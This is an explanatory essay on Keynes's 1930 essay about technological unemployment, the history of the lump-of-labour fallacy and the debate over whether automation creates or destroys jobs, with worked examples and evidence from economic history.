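# Keynes, the lump-of-labour fallacy and the dispute over automation and jobs

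## What Keynes wrote about machines and jobs, and what the fallacy is

Technological unemployment arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Writers on automation usually trace the term to a short essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946), *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Many economists say that anyone who expects machines to cause lasting unemployment has wrongly assumed that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people to do. They call this mistake the lump-of-labour fallacy.

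Writers on automation often count Keynes among the people who worried for nothing. *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), a teaching article from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, lists him with earlier worriers such as Queen Elizabeth I, who refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589, and the Luddites, textile workers who tried to stop the mechanisation of their trade in the early nineteenth century. According to the article, their fears did not come true. On another reading, Keynes never supposed that the amount of work was fixed, and was writing about how quickly workers can move from old jobs to new ones. Choosing between these readings depends on what he wrote and on what is meant by the lump-of-labour fallacy, a term economists have used in more than one way.

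### The essay of 1930

According to the note printed with it in his collected writings, Keynes first presented *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1928 as a talk to several small societies, including one at Winchester College, a boys' school, and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge. He expanded his notes into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and published the text in two instalments in the weekly *Nation and Athenaeum* on 11 and 18 October that year. According to Jespersen's *Keynes in transition*, Keynes edited it further for his book *Essays in Persuasion*, published in late 1931.

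The Wall Street crash of 1929 therefore falls between the first talks and the printed text. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, a history of how economists have used the term, say it is unclear whether the crash changed Keynes's argument, because only one version was printed. Sellarès (2020), in *Keynes in Madrid and the delightful people*, lists a Spanish summary of the Madrid lecture among his sources, but it does not settle the question because that lecture also came after the crash.

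Keynes began by saying that people were "wildly mistaken" to think that the great age of progress was over and that Britain could expect decline. He thought the country was suffering from "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes", and he named three problems: technical efficiency had been rising faster than the economy could absorb labour, living standards had improved a little too quickly, and the banking system was keeping interest rates from falling as fast as they needed to. Even in the passage where he introduced labour-saving technology, he treated it as one of several causes of the trouble.

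Keynes also estimated that all this confusion, monetary mistakes included, wasted no more than 7½ per cent of national income. For every pound (20 shillings) it could have had, Britain had only 18 shillings and sixpence. But he added that this smaller sum was as much as the full pound would have been five or six years earlier. On his figures, then, Britain had lost about half a decade of growth. He did not explain how he reached the estimate, and it does not show how many of the unemployed had lost their jobs to machines.

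Much of the rest of the essay's first half is economic history, which Keynes used to justify his optimism. He wrote that the average person's living standard in the civilised parts of the world had hardly changed for about four thousand years before 1700. Then capital began to accumulate at compound interest and inventions multiplied, and living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold. The pace was still increasing. Output per head in American factories was 40 per cent higher in 1925 than in 1919. Keynes thought that within his readers' lifetimes, people might be able to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort.

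Keynes wrote that the speed of these changes was hurting people for the moment, and that they were suffering from a "new disease", technological unemployment. He defined it as unemployment that appears when the discovery of ways to economise on labour is "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Whether inventions cause it therefore depends on how quickly new uses for labour appear, however many or few tasks machines take over. Keynes immediately added that the condition was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", but he did not say how long the phase would last or what would end it. The adjustment-speed argument is the claim that new work does appear, but too slowly to prevent a period of unemployment.

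Keynes then predicted that by about 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. This would take only modest growth, about 1.4 per cent a year for a fourfold rise and 2.1 per cent for an eightfold rise. For the rest of the essay he assumed the eightfold rise for the sake of argument, and asked what people would do with it.

His answer depends on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them makes them superior to others. Keynes granted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would prefer to spend their remaining energy on things other than getting richer. If there were no important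 wars and no important growth in population, he thought humanity could solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a century, or at least come within sight of solving it. This is the satiation argument, that people will choose to work less once their absolute needs are met.

Keynes suggested the fifteen-hour week as a way of coping with too much leisure. Evolution and habit had trained people to strive, he wrote, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" when they no longer had to. For ages to come everybody would need some work in order to be contented. People would therefore share out "what work there is still to be done" as widely as possible, and three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might put off the problem for a long time. The quoted phrase is the closest the essay comes to the language of a fixed amount of work. But the people in the passage are eight times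 richer than Keynes's readers and want something to do. This second half of the essay also discusses the love of money, the art of living well and the hope that economists might one day be as humble and competent as dentists, but it never mentions the word "unemployment".

The essay makes one claim about Britain and its neighbours in 1930 and another about rich countries in 2030, and gives different reasons for each. Küsters and Schneider read all 153 articles that mention technological unemployment in twelve leading economics journals and found that authors who invoke Keynes frequently confuse the two claims. Some present technological unemployment as his prediction for the future, when he was describing a problem of his own time. The mistake is slightly excusable, because Keynes did say that his readers would hear a great deal about this "new disease" in the years to come.

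### An older term than the essay

Authors also commonly credit Keynes with inventing the term, probably wrongly. The earliest use that Küsters and Schneider found is in an article by Sumner Slichter of Cornell University, published in the American magazine *The New Republic* on 8 February 1928. *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, by Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, introduces Slichter as "perhaps the most influential industrial economist in America". Slichter started from official figures that showed large falls in factory and railway employment. He attributed the unemployment to technology and the business cycle, but played down the business cycle. Küsters and Schneider say that Slichter "probably" coined the term, and some caution is reasonable because Keynes was giving his first talks in the same year.

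Slichter was the gloomier of the two. He believed that governments and banks had the business cycle under better control, and that this would expose a problem that booms and slumps had hidden. He wrote that "technological" unemployment would be "with us permanently". The magazine's editors agreed with much of his diagnosis. *The new industrial revolution and wages* reprints a passage in which they accepted the textbook view that higher productivity helps workers in the long run, but pointed out that the short run "may continue for years". They asked what would give work to the people industry no longer needed.

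Americans took up the term quickly. Later that month the *New York Times* ran a headline about the "march of the machine" making idle hands, according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*. By November Ebert (1928), in *Man vs Machine Enter the Mechanical Salesman*, a labour magazine article about vending machines, was calling "technological unemployment" a newly invented phrase for what workers faced. A year later Lewisohn (1929), in *Unemployment The Price of Progress or the Sign of Decay*, complained that people discussed "so-called technological unemployment" as if it were wholly new, when growing industries had always displaced workers. Keynes did not claim to have coined the term. He wrote that some readers might not yet have heard the name, which suggests that he expected others to know it.

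### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to be done. If that were true, every hour worked by a machine, an immigrant or an older employee who put off retirement would be an hour lost to somebody else. Economists reject this idea because the amount of work people want done changes with prices, incomes and inventions, and because labour-saving technology can create demand for labour.

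The objection is much older than the name "lump-of-labour fallacy". The Belgian economist Walter Van Trier, whose history of it appears in English in Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID*, cites a 1780 pamphlet on cotton machines. It was written after riots in Lancashire and is attributed to a magistrate, Dorning Rasbotham. According to the pamphlet, the rioters believed that there was a certain quantity of labour to perform, so a machine that did a quarter of it must put a quarter of the workers out of work. Rasbotham replied that there was no such thing as "a precise limited quantity of labour".

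The lump-of-labour fallacy gets its name from David Schloss's 1891 article "Why Working-Men Dislike Piece-Work", which discussed payment by the item instead of by the hour. Schloss had worked on Charles Booth's survey of life and labour in London and later became a senior official at the Board of Trade. He thought some of the workers' objections were fair, such as the complaint that employers cut the rate once men began to earn well on it. But he rejected the idea that a man who works as hard as he can takes work from someone else. He described a dockyard worker who made about twice as many washers on piece-work as he had on day wages, and who said he knew he was doing wrong because he was taking away another man's work. Schloss attributed such scruples to what he called "the theory of the Lump of Labour", which holds that there is "a certain fixed amount of work to be done" and that workers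 should each do little enough to spread it over everyone.

Schloss used machinery to show that this was absurd. He argued that nobody who thinks clearly would try to help the unemployed by replacing steam ploughs with iron ones, then iron ploughs with wooden ones, and finally wooden ploughs with bare fingers. A worker who holds back his effort, he argued, makes the same mistake. So the fallacy was connected with machines from the beginning, although Schloss was writing about piece-work.

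The fallacy originally had no such connection with working hours, though economists now most often associate it with them. Walker points out in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* that Schloss expressly set aside the length of the working day and was sympathetic to an eight-hour day. In Walker's account, the argument about hours came chiefly from John Rae, who in 1894 supported the eight-hour day but attacked the hope that it would cure unemployment. Employers' associations and newspaper editors then took up Rae's conclusion. Walker, a trade unionist who favours shorter hours, calls the fallacy a "counterfeit", arguing that economists have never shown that advocates of shorter hours believe in a fixed amount of work. He has a good case on hours, but there is better support for the charge that some workers held back effort because they believed the amount of work was fixed. Schloss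 quoted a labourers' union rule that warned members against doing double work and so leaving others without employment.

Walker also compared three economics dictionaries and found that they define the fallacy in the same way but give different reasons why it is wrong. The Oxford dictionary's reason is that the demand for labour may depend on wages. According to the Routledge dictionary, believers underrate what government policy can do to stimulate an economy, and according to a Canadian one, they forget new wants and new industries. A person could accept that new industries will eventually employ everyone and still doubt that this will happen soon.

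The phrase "lump of labour" was already a term of reproach early in the twentieth century. Philip Wicksteed wrote of "lump-of-labour economics" in *The Common Sense of Political Economy*, but added that critics must fully recognise the hardships of uneven progress if they hoped to defeat it. Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) quotes a 1917 book on trade unions in which Robert Hoxie noted how much economists scorned unionists for the theory. Hoxie thought the economists were right about society as a whole in the long run, but said that for the workers concerned there was no "society as a whole".

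Generations of students then learned the phrase from Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, first published in 1948. The textbook dominated introductory teaching in the United States for thirty years, according to *Paul A. Samuelson and the evolution of modern economics* (Oxford University Press, 2017). By the end of the century it had sold more than four million copies and was available in 41 languages. Küsters and Schneider, who digitised all nineteen editions, report that the book has regularly included a passage on the lump-of-labour fallacy since the second edition.

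They quote it from the twelfth edition (1985), and it is more sympathetic than the word "fallacy" suggests. Samuelson wrote that the belief in a fixed amount of useful work "may arise from experiencing technological unemployment or depression". He therefore treated technological unemployment as something people do experience, and the fallacy as a wrong conclusion they draw from it. He saw that conclusion behind campaigns for a shorter working week and "featherbedding", union rules that make employers keep more workers than they need. He called such measures "defeatist restrictionism". When unemployment was too high, he wanted macroeconomic policy to supply enough jobs overall, which for economists of his generation mainly meant more government spending.

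Another version of the passage in Samuelson's textbook, quoted by Walker, deals directly with workers whose industry has changed its technology. Samuelson wrote that lower relative wages and the movement of labour and capital to other places and trades "will eventually provide new jobs for the displaced workers". He did not specify how long this would take.

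## Why most economists expect lost jobs to be replaced

Samuelson was confident that displaced workers would eventually find new jobs. Economists had long held this view, and most still hold some version of it. According to Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation*, they usually ask why so many jobs are left after centuries of new technologies if technology permanently puts people out of work. They explain the remaining jobs by compensation effects, which are processes by which a labour-saving technology also creates demand for labour, in the same industry or elsewhere.

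### How labour-saving machines create work

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say described most of these effects in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803). He conceded that a new machine puts some people out of work, as when a city installs water pipes and its water-carriers lose their income. But he pointed out that laying the pipes creates work for carpenters, masons, smiths and paviours. Making the machines is the most obvious compensation effect, but a limited one. A firm normally buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves, so making it will usually take less labour than it replaces. Much of that work also ends once the machine is running.

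Say put more weight on lower prices. He reckoned one printer could do the work of 200 copyists, so 199 of every 200 copyists lost their jobs at first. But printed books were cheap and easier to read, people bought far more of them, and there were soon more printers than there had ever been copyists. Including type-founders, paper-makers, bookbinders and booksellers, Say guessed that the book trade employed a hundred times as many people as before, though he admitted that nobody could calculate the exact number.

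Prices do not always fall at once, because an inventor who can keep a method secret also keeps the saving as profit. Say thought that secrets never last long and that competition would then bring the price down. In the meantime, the inventor can invest the profit. The English economist David Ricardo reasoned in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that an employer who adds to his capital will take on more labourers. Part of the saving may also go to workers who keep their jobs and earn more because they produce more. They then have more to spend, often in trades unrelated to the machine.

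Some of this spending goes on products that did not exist before. Say estimated that in Roman times twenty people pounded as much grain by hand as two could grind in a modern mill. The mill still produces enough flour to feed the other eighteen, who can make something new and exchange it for flour. This works only if people want new things. Ricardo relied here on Adam Smith, who wrote that the stomach limits the desire for food but that the desire for comforts and ornaments "seems to have no limit or certain boundary".

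In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo divide production into tasks. Making a shirt, for instance, takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales, and either people or machines can do each of these. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more labour for the tasks that people still do. They call this the productivity effect, and it covers much of what Say had in mind.

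The two effects pull in opposite directions, and either can be larger. Workers' total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share. Suppose output is worth 100 and workers receive 60. If automation cuts labour's share to 55 per cent and raises output to 120, workers receive 66. If it raises output only to 105, they receive a little under 58. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the greatest danger to workers comes from "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. They give automated customer service as an example.

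On this account, the invention of new tasks that people do better than machines has protected workers in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In the nineteenth century the new tasks included those of machinists, conductors and managers, and computers later created work for programmers and database designers. In the simplest version of the model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, machines do all those up to a point I, and labour's share of income is N − I. Automation raises I and new tasks raise N, so labour keeps its share only if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not claim, as Say did, that the ultimate effect of machinery is wholly favourable, and they reject the idea that every technology that raises productivity must also raise the demand for labour.

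### A hundred shoemakers

A small example shows how full compensation could work. Suppose 100 shoemakers each make one pair of shoes a day and sell it for a day's wage, with no other costs. A new tool then lets each of them make two pairs a day, and competition halves the price. How many shoemakers the trade still needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If this elasticity is e at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of pairs bought by 2^e. Each shoemaker now makes twice as many, so the number of shoemakers the trade needs is

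100 × 2^e ÷ 2 = 100 × 2^(e−1)

| Price elasticity (e) | Pairs bought per day | Shoemakers employed | Effect on spending in other trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 29 days' wages more |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | no change |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 41 days' wages less |

When the elasticity is 0.5, 29 shoemakers lose their jobs. But buyers' daily spending on shoes falls from 100 days' wages to 71, so they save exactly what the 29 used to earn. If they spend the savings on haircuts and furniture, that money can employ 29 people at the same wage. When the elasticity is 1.5, the shoe trade takes on 41 more workers, but buyers spend more on shoes, so other trades lose the money that paid for 41 jobs.

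Total employment is therefore the same in all three cases, and the elasticity affects only where people work. Someone who looked only at the shoe trade would see heavy job losses in the first case and a boom in the third. The community is better off either way. In the first case it gets 41 extra pairs of shoes a day, plus whatever the 29 former shoemakers now produce. This is the economists' best answer to the claim that a machine which halves the labour in a pair of shoes must reduce the total amount of work.

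Ricardo once held almost the same view. He thought that the capital which had employed displaced workers would employ them on something else. In his example, machinery let the same workers make four times as many stockings when people wanted only twice as many, so half the stocking-makers would have to go. That corresponds to an elasticity of demand of 0.5 and a price that falls to a quarter of its old level.

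### What has to go right

The 29 jobs come back only if buyers spend the money they save, they spend it on things that people make, and the displaced shoemakers move quickly into the trades that are hiring. Economists have raised objections to each of these conditions.

Buyers can spend the saving only if it reaches them. In a list quoted in Küsters and Schneider's history, the economist Hans Staehle gave four rates in 1940 that determine how an invention affects employment. They are the rates at which the invention reduces the labour needed, this reduction lowers costs, lower costs reduce prices, and demand responds to lower prices. The shoemaker example makes the second and third rates as favourable as possible, because wages are the only cost and the price falls by the whole saving.

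If wages are only 60 per cent of the cost of a pair of shoes and leather is the rest, doubling the shoemakers' productivity lowers the price by 30 per cent instead of 50. With an elasticity of 1, 71 of the 100 shoemakers keep their jobs, and keeping all of them would require an elasticity of about 1.9. Some of the lost work reappears at the tannery because people buy more shoes. But if a manufacturer without competitors leaves the price unchanged, buyers save nothing, and whether other jobs replace the lost ones depends on whether anyone spends or invests the extra profit.

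Ricardo's objection mainly concerns the second condition, what the money buys. In the third edition of his *Principles* (1821), he added a chapter, "On Machinery", saying he had changed his mind. He imagines a capitalist with £20,000, who has £7,000 in buildings and tools and uses £13,000 to pay workers. In an ordinary year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. This replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, which the capitalist consumes.

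In Ricardo's example, a capitalist sets half of his men to building a machine for a year. Nobody loses work while they are building it. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But once he has consumed his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to pay workers, down from £13,000. At the same wages, he must lay off well over half of them. He is no worse off, because the remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods to replace his £5,500 and give him the same profit. Ricardo concluded that workers' suspicion of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

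The shoemakers' customers had savings to spend because output rose, but in Ricardo's example the output of necessities falls by half, since money that used to pay wages every year is now tied up in a machine. Ricardo also pointed out that the way rich people spend their income matters to workers, because a landlord who keeps servants employs more people than one who spends the same sum on fine clothes and furniture. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted Ricardo's example as one of only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of wages. The other was a machine that consumed more of the goods workers live on than it produced. Ricardo had made a similar point about farmers who replace men with horses and feed the horses with what the men used to eat.

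Even Ricardo, the most famous economist to abandon the compensation argument, did not think that the damage would last. He expected machinery to make goods cheaper and saving easier for capitalists, whose yearly savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the one workers had lost, though he did not say how many years this would take. He added that he had imagined a sudden invention only to make the principle clear, and that real inventions come gradually. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

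In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx attacked the third condition. In Küsters and Schneider's account, he denied that machinery naturally creates jobs in other industries for the workers it displaces. Those workers had usually learned one specialised skill, and when it lost its value they had to look for work in a labour market that was already full. Marx also held that capitalism produces and depends on a "reserve army" of unemployed workers, because employers keep investing more in machinery relative to labour. The point about skills does not depend on the theory of the reserve army and is much easier to accept.

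Economists far from Marx have made the same point. Joseph Schumpeter, who admired capitalism's capacity for "creative destruction", thought that the American economy of the 1920s had absorbed many more workers than technology displaced. But he also wrote that many job losses that looked temporary in the statistics were permanent, and that workers who did find new jobs often found them late and at a lower level of skill. Alvin Hansen argued in 1932 that technological unemployment would be impossible if wages were flexible enough, and attributed it to the time wages and other earnings take to adjust to higher productivity. Küsters and Schneider quote both men.

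Economic theory is still weak on the period of adjustment. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, that most models compare the economy before a technological change with the economy after everyone has adjusted to it. Such models leave out the unemployment, mismatched skills and slow-moving wages in between. The shoemaker example has the same defect, because it shows that 29 jobs can appear elsewhere but not how long they take to appear. While the 29 displaced workers are unemployed, they spend less, so the bakers and landlords who depended on that spending lose income too.

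### The historical record

The mechanisation of American farming is the best-known case in support of the compensation argument. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, labour's share of the value of farm output fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work. Agriculture was then about a third of the economy, but the total demand for labour still grew. Production shifted towards industry, where labour's share was much larger and rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890 as factories created new kinds of job.

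Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of the two effects since the Second World War. They looked for changes in labour's share of income within each American industry that the relative cost of labour and machines could not explain. They attributed unexplained falls to automation and unexplained rises to new tasks, so their figures are inferred from income data, not from counts of jobs. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.7 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. Productivity also grew more slowly, and growth in the total wage bill per head of population fell from 2.5 per cent a year in the earlier period to 1.33 per cent.

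David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured new work more directly in a 2024 study, which they summarise in Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*. They compared editions of the reference books in which US Census Bureau staff look up the job titles people write on their forms, to see when the bureau added each title. They found that just over 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job specialties introduced since 1940.

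This figure is also an estimate. The economists calculated the share of new titles in each broad occupational group and applied it to the number of people working in that group, which assumes that new titles have as many workers on average as old ones. A title can also be dated later than the job began. The bureau adds a job when enough people do it, according to a university news story reprinted by SciTechDaily, so fingernail technicians became a category only in 2000. Still, the result is very hard to reconcile with a fixed amount of work, because most Americans in 2018 would have had nothing to do if work had been limited to the jobs of 1940.

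This figure doesn't show how long adjustment took. It compares two dates 78 years apart, long enough for almost the whole workforce to retire and be replaced. A typist who lost her job in 1975 and never worked again would not affect it, provided somebody else was working in a new occupation in 2018. New jobs often go to people other than those who lost old ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that, in a follow-up study by the same four economists, workers under 30 and people with more education were the most likely to do new kinds of work.

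From 1940 to 1980, new work appeared largely in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, according to Microeconomic Insights, it has appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. A displaced factory worker without a degree therefore had fewer good jobs to move into after 1980 than before. Autor and his colleagues also used patents to separate inventions that replace workers from inventions that extend what workers can do. Over the past four decades, the first kind has done increasing harm to employment, while the benefit of the second kind has not grown. They tentatively suggest that the first kind may be outpacing the second.

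### What economists reject

In print, few economists deny that technological unemployment can happen. Küsters and Schneider set aside 20 of their 153 journal articles as irrelevant or insubstantial and classified the other 133. Of these, 97 stated or implied that technological unemployment is possible, 4 that it is impossible, and 32 gave no indication. Only 36 articles said that it had actually happened, and their most common example was the United States in the 1920s and 1930s.

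Economists are much more sceptical about permanent unemployment. Thirty articles discuss technological unemployment only as temporary, 3 only as permanent, and 5 as both. The remaining 95 do not indicate how long it might last.

These counts are not a poll of the profession, because Küsters and Schneider searched for articles that use the term, and an economist who thinks the idea is confused may never use it. They also warn that economists may agree less than they appear to, because 85 of the 133 articles never define technological unemployment. Two economists could both call it possible when one means that some weavers will be out of work for a year and the other means that the national unemployment rate will rise permanently.

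Students may never meet the term. Küsters and Schneider did not find it in any of 43 economics textbooks from 2004 to 2014, although about a third of the books discussed machines replacing workers. None expressed concern that technology might permanently reduce the demand for labour. The few that suggested a policy all recommended help with retraining, which helps people who have trouble moving to new jobs but would do little good if there were no new jobs.

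## Whether Keynes assumed a fixed amount of work

Economists who write about the lump-of-labour fallacy seldom accuse Keynes of it by name. The St. Louis Fed article comes closest. It explains the fallacy and lists him among people who worried needlessly, but it does not show that he worried because he thought the amount of work was fixed.

Critics who discuss Keynes's essay in detail usually fault it for something other than assuming a fixed amount of work. In extracts on Econlib, an economics website, Richard Freeman, Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argue that he misjudged how people respond to higher wages. The Adam Smith Institute, in *Where Keynes went wrong in Economic Possibilities For Our Grandchildren*, complains that he did not separate paid work from housework, where it thinks the big fall in hours has happened.

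Most accusations of the lump-of-labour fallacy are aimed at people who want shorter working hours, some of whom cite Keynes. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky wrote in the *Daily Mail* that union leaders who demand a four-day week want to spread jobs as widely as possible. Progressive Economy Forum's *Rejoinder to Robert Skidelsky* treats this as an accusation of the fallacy. Skidelsky made a different criticism of Keynes, that he had underestimated people's appetite for goods.

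Keynes could still have assumed a fixed amount of work without anyone pointing it out. His claims about 1930 and 2030 rest on different reasons, so one could depend on that assumption even if the other does not.

### The claim about 1930

Keynes's definition of technological unemployment compares how fast we find ways to save labour with how fast we find new uses for it. If the amount of work were fixed, there would be no new uses to find. Keynes also wrote of "the enormous anomaly of unemployment in a world full of wants". Someone who believed in a fixed amount of work would not see unemployment as an anomaly once machines had done part of that work. In another 1930 article, *The Great Slump of 1930*, Keynes called the slump a nightmare that would pass, because nature's resources and "men's devices" were as fertile as before.

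A little arithmetic shows how slow adjustment can cause high unemployment even when there is no shortage of work in the long run. Let d be the share of jobs that machines displace each year, f the yearly rate at which unemployed people find work, and u the unemployment rate. Each year machines put d(1 − u) of the labour force out of work, and fu of it finds new jobs. Unemployment settles where the two are equal, which gives

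u = d/(d + f)

When f is 2, people take six months on average to find a job. When f is 0.5, they take two years.

| Jobs displaced per year (d) | Unemployment if f = 2 | Unemployment if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 17% |

In all four cases every displaced worker eventually finds a job, but in the worst case about a sixth of the labour force is out of work at any time. The lump-of-labour fallacy corresponds to an f of zero, where displaced workers never find new work and unemployment would eventually reach 100 per cent however small d was. Keynes only had to assume that f was low compared with d.

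The table gives the levels at which unemployment settles. Keynes's word "outrunning" fits the period before they settle, when more people are losing jobs than finding them. Suppose d jumps from 2 to 10 per cent while f drops from 2 to 0.5. Unemployment then climbs from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after three. If both rates later return to their old values, unemployment falls almost to 1 per cent within two years. That would be a "temporary phase of maladjustment" in Keynes's sense, though it could do a lot of damage while it lasted.

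Two economists of the period thought that displaced workers needed more than time to find new jobs. Alvin Hansen, who blamed technological unemployment on slow-moving wages, also thought that booms provided the new jobs. According to Küsters and Schneider, he concluded that technological unemployment would get worse if governments eliminated the business cycle. Slichter had expected that a calmer economy would only expose the problem. Both men assumed that new work would appear under the right conditions, which is incompatible with a fixed amount of work.

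American telephone operators provide unusually good evidence from Keynes's own time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) studied what happened to them when companies replaced manual exchanges with dial equipment, which let callers connect themselves. Cities switched at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Their data cover 2,845 cities in the censuses of 1910 to 1940, and 307 of these cities switched to dial between 1917 and 1940.

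The number of young women working as operators fell sharply after a switch. But young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work made up for the lost operator jobs. Ten years later, however, women who were already operators at the time of the switch were more likely than operators in other cities to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations.

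A re-analysis, *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026), confirms that dial equipment reduced the number of operators but finds that Feigenbaum and Gross overstated the effect. They had adjusted for each city's population in the same census year as the employment figures. Growing cities hired more operators anyway, and this adjustment hid differences in growth that existed before the switch to dial.

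The operators' case is strong evidence against the idea that the amount of work is fixed, since the next cohort found other jobs. It also shows that Keynes's word "temporary" is too reassuring. Part of the adjustment happened because new people took the new jobs, and some of the women who had lost their jobs as operators never fully recovered.

### Why new work might come slowly

The main objection to Keynes's claim about 1930 is that he asserted that new uses for labour had fallen behind but never explained why they should come slowly. Faster technical progress displaces more workers, but it also lowers prices and raises incomes faster, so compensation effects ought to speed up as well.

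Keynes's Cambridge colleague Dennis Robertson offered an explanation in *Is Mechanization a Danger?* (1933). He distrusted sensational stories about single machines, because people could have told similar ones in earlier decades that had reasonably full employment. He worried more that displaced factory workers had fewer places to find work, because the trades that used to take them in were themselves using less labour. Farming needed fewer people, machines were replacing musicians and street-cleaners, and even shops and wholesalers had begun to look for "waste".

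A recent economic model supports a similar idea, that the same amount of automation can do more harm when it comes faster. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) reports that automation tends to hit clusters of related occupations, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily move into are often shrinking too. Because automation spread over about four decades, the labour market could still absorb roughly two-thirds of the resulting shifts in demand. The paper finds that the labour market would be much less able to absorb the shock if AI reached the same scale by 2030. This is a simulation, and it deals largely with wages.

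Keynes hinted at another explanation when he complained that the banking system was keeping interest rates too high. High rates discourage firms from building factories and people from building houses, projects that could employ displaced workers. He developed the point in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where employment depends on effective demand, the spending that actually takes place. People may want more goods and still not spend enough to employ everyone. Robertson had already quoted the London economist T. E. Gregory's remark that people sometimes want the security of "holding free balances", meaning money, more than they want additional goods.

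Suppose a country's whole workforce can produce goods worth 100, and people spend 80 per cent of their income on consumption. Firms must then invest 20 for all the goods to be sold. New machines then let the same workforce produce 110. At that income people would consume 88, so firms would have to invest 22. If they still invest only 20, total spending stays at 100, and firms can meet it with 91 per cent of the workforce. The other 9 per cent lose their jobs, but all those jobs would return if lower interest rates led firms to invest 2 more.

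While spending stays at 100, the amount of work is fixed, and a worker who does more leaves less for someone else. The fallacy is to think that nothing can change the amount of work. In Keynes's later theory it can rise or fall, and nothing guarantees enough work for everyone.

This only partly answers the objection, because Keynes never combined the two accounts. In the passage that Progressive Economy Forum quotes from *The General Theory*, he took workers' skills, the available equipment and consumers' tastes as given, which leaves out new technology. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* also separates the unemployment caused by slumps, which *The General Theory* was meant to cure, from the technological unemployment of the essay. Keynes could have accepted how the example above combines them, but he did not make that argument in 1930.

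A writer at the time could accept technological unemployment without believing that the amount of work was limited, as Gregory did in *Mechanization and Progress* (The Spectator, 1933). He argued that machines create a different kind of economy, with jobs that would be impossible without them, and pointed out that the telegraph displaced no labour when it was first introduced. But he also wrote that technological unemployment "is not to be denied" and that mechanisation had caused particular groups much undeserved suffering.

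### The claim about 2030

Keynes's prediction that people would share out the remaining work looks much more like the fallacy. He wrote that they would "spread the bread thin on the butter", and Schloss had used almost the same image for workers who wanted the lump of labour "spread out thin". But Schloss's workers shared out jobs because they needed the wages, which the people in Keynes's essay do not need.

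The amount of work in Keynes's future also depends on how much people want to consume. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts the average British working week in 1931 at 46.5 hours. If output per hour rose 25-fold and people wanted eight times as many goods, they would need to work

46.5 × 8 ÷ 25 ≈ 15 hours

If people wanted 16 times as many goods, they would work about 30 hours, and if they wanted 25 times as many, they would work as long as before. The satiation argument is therefore a forecast about wants, which may be wrong but doesn't assume a fixed amount of work.

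The sum does show a gap in his forecast. For people to live eight times better on a fifteen-hour week, output per hour would have to grow by about 3.3 per cent a year for a century, if the same share of people worked. Keynes said only that technical efficiency in Europe was growing by more than 1 per cent a year.

Satiation would not cause unemployment in the ordinary sense either, because people who want nothing more have no reason to look for extra paid work. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, an article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, argues that there is no reason to expect a permanent shortage of jobs even if people satisfied all their wants.

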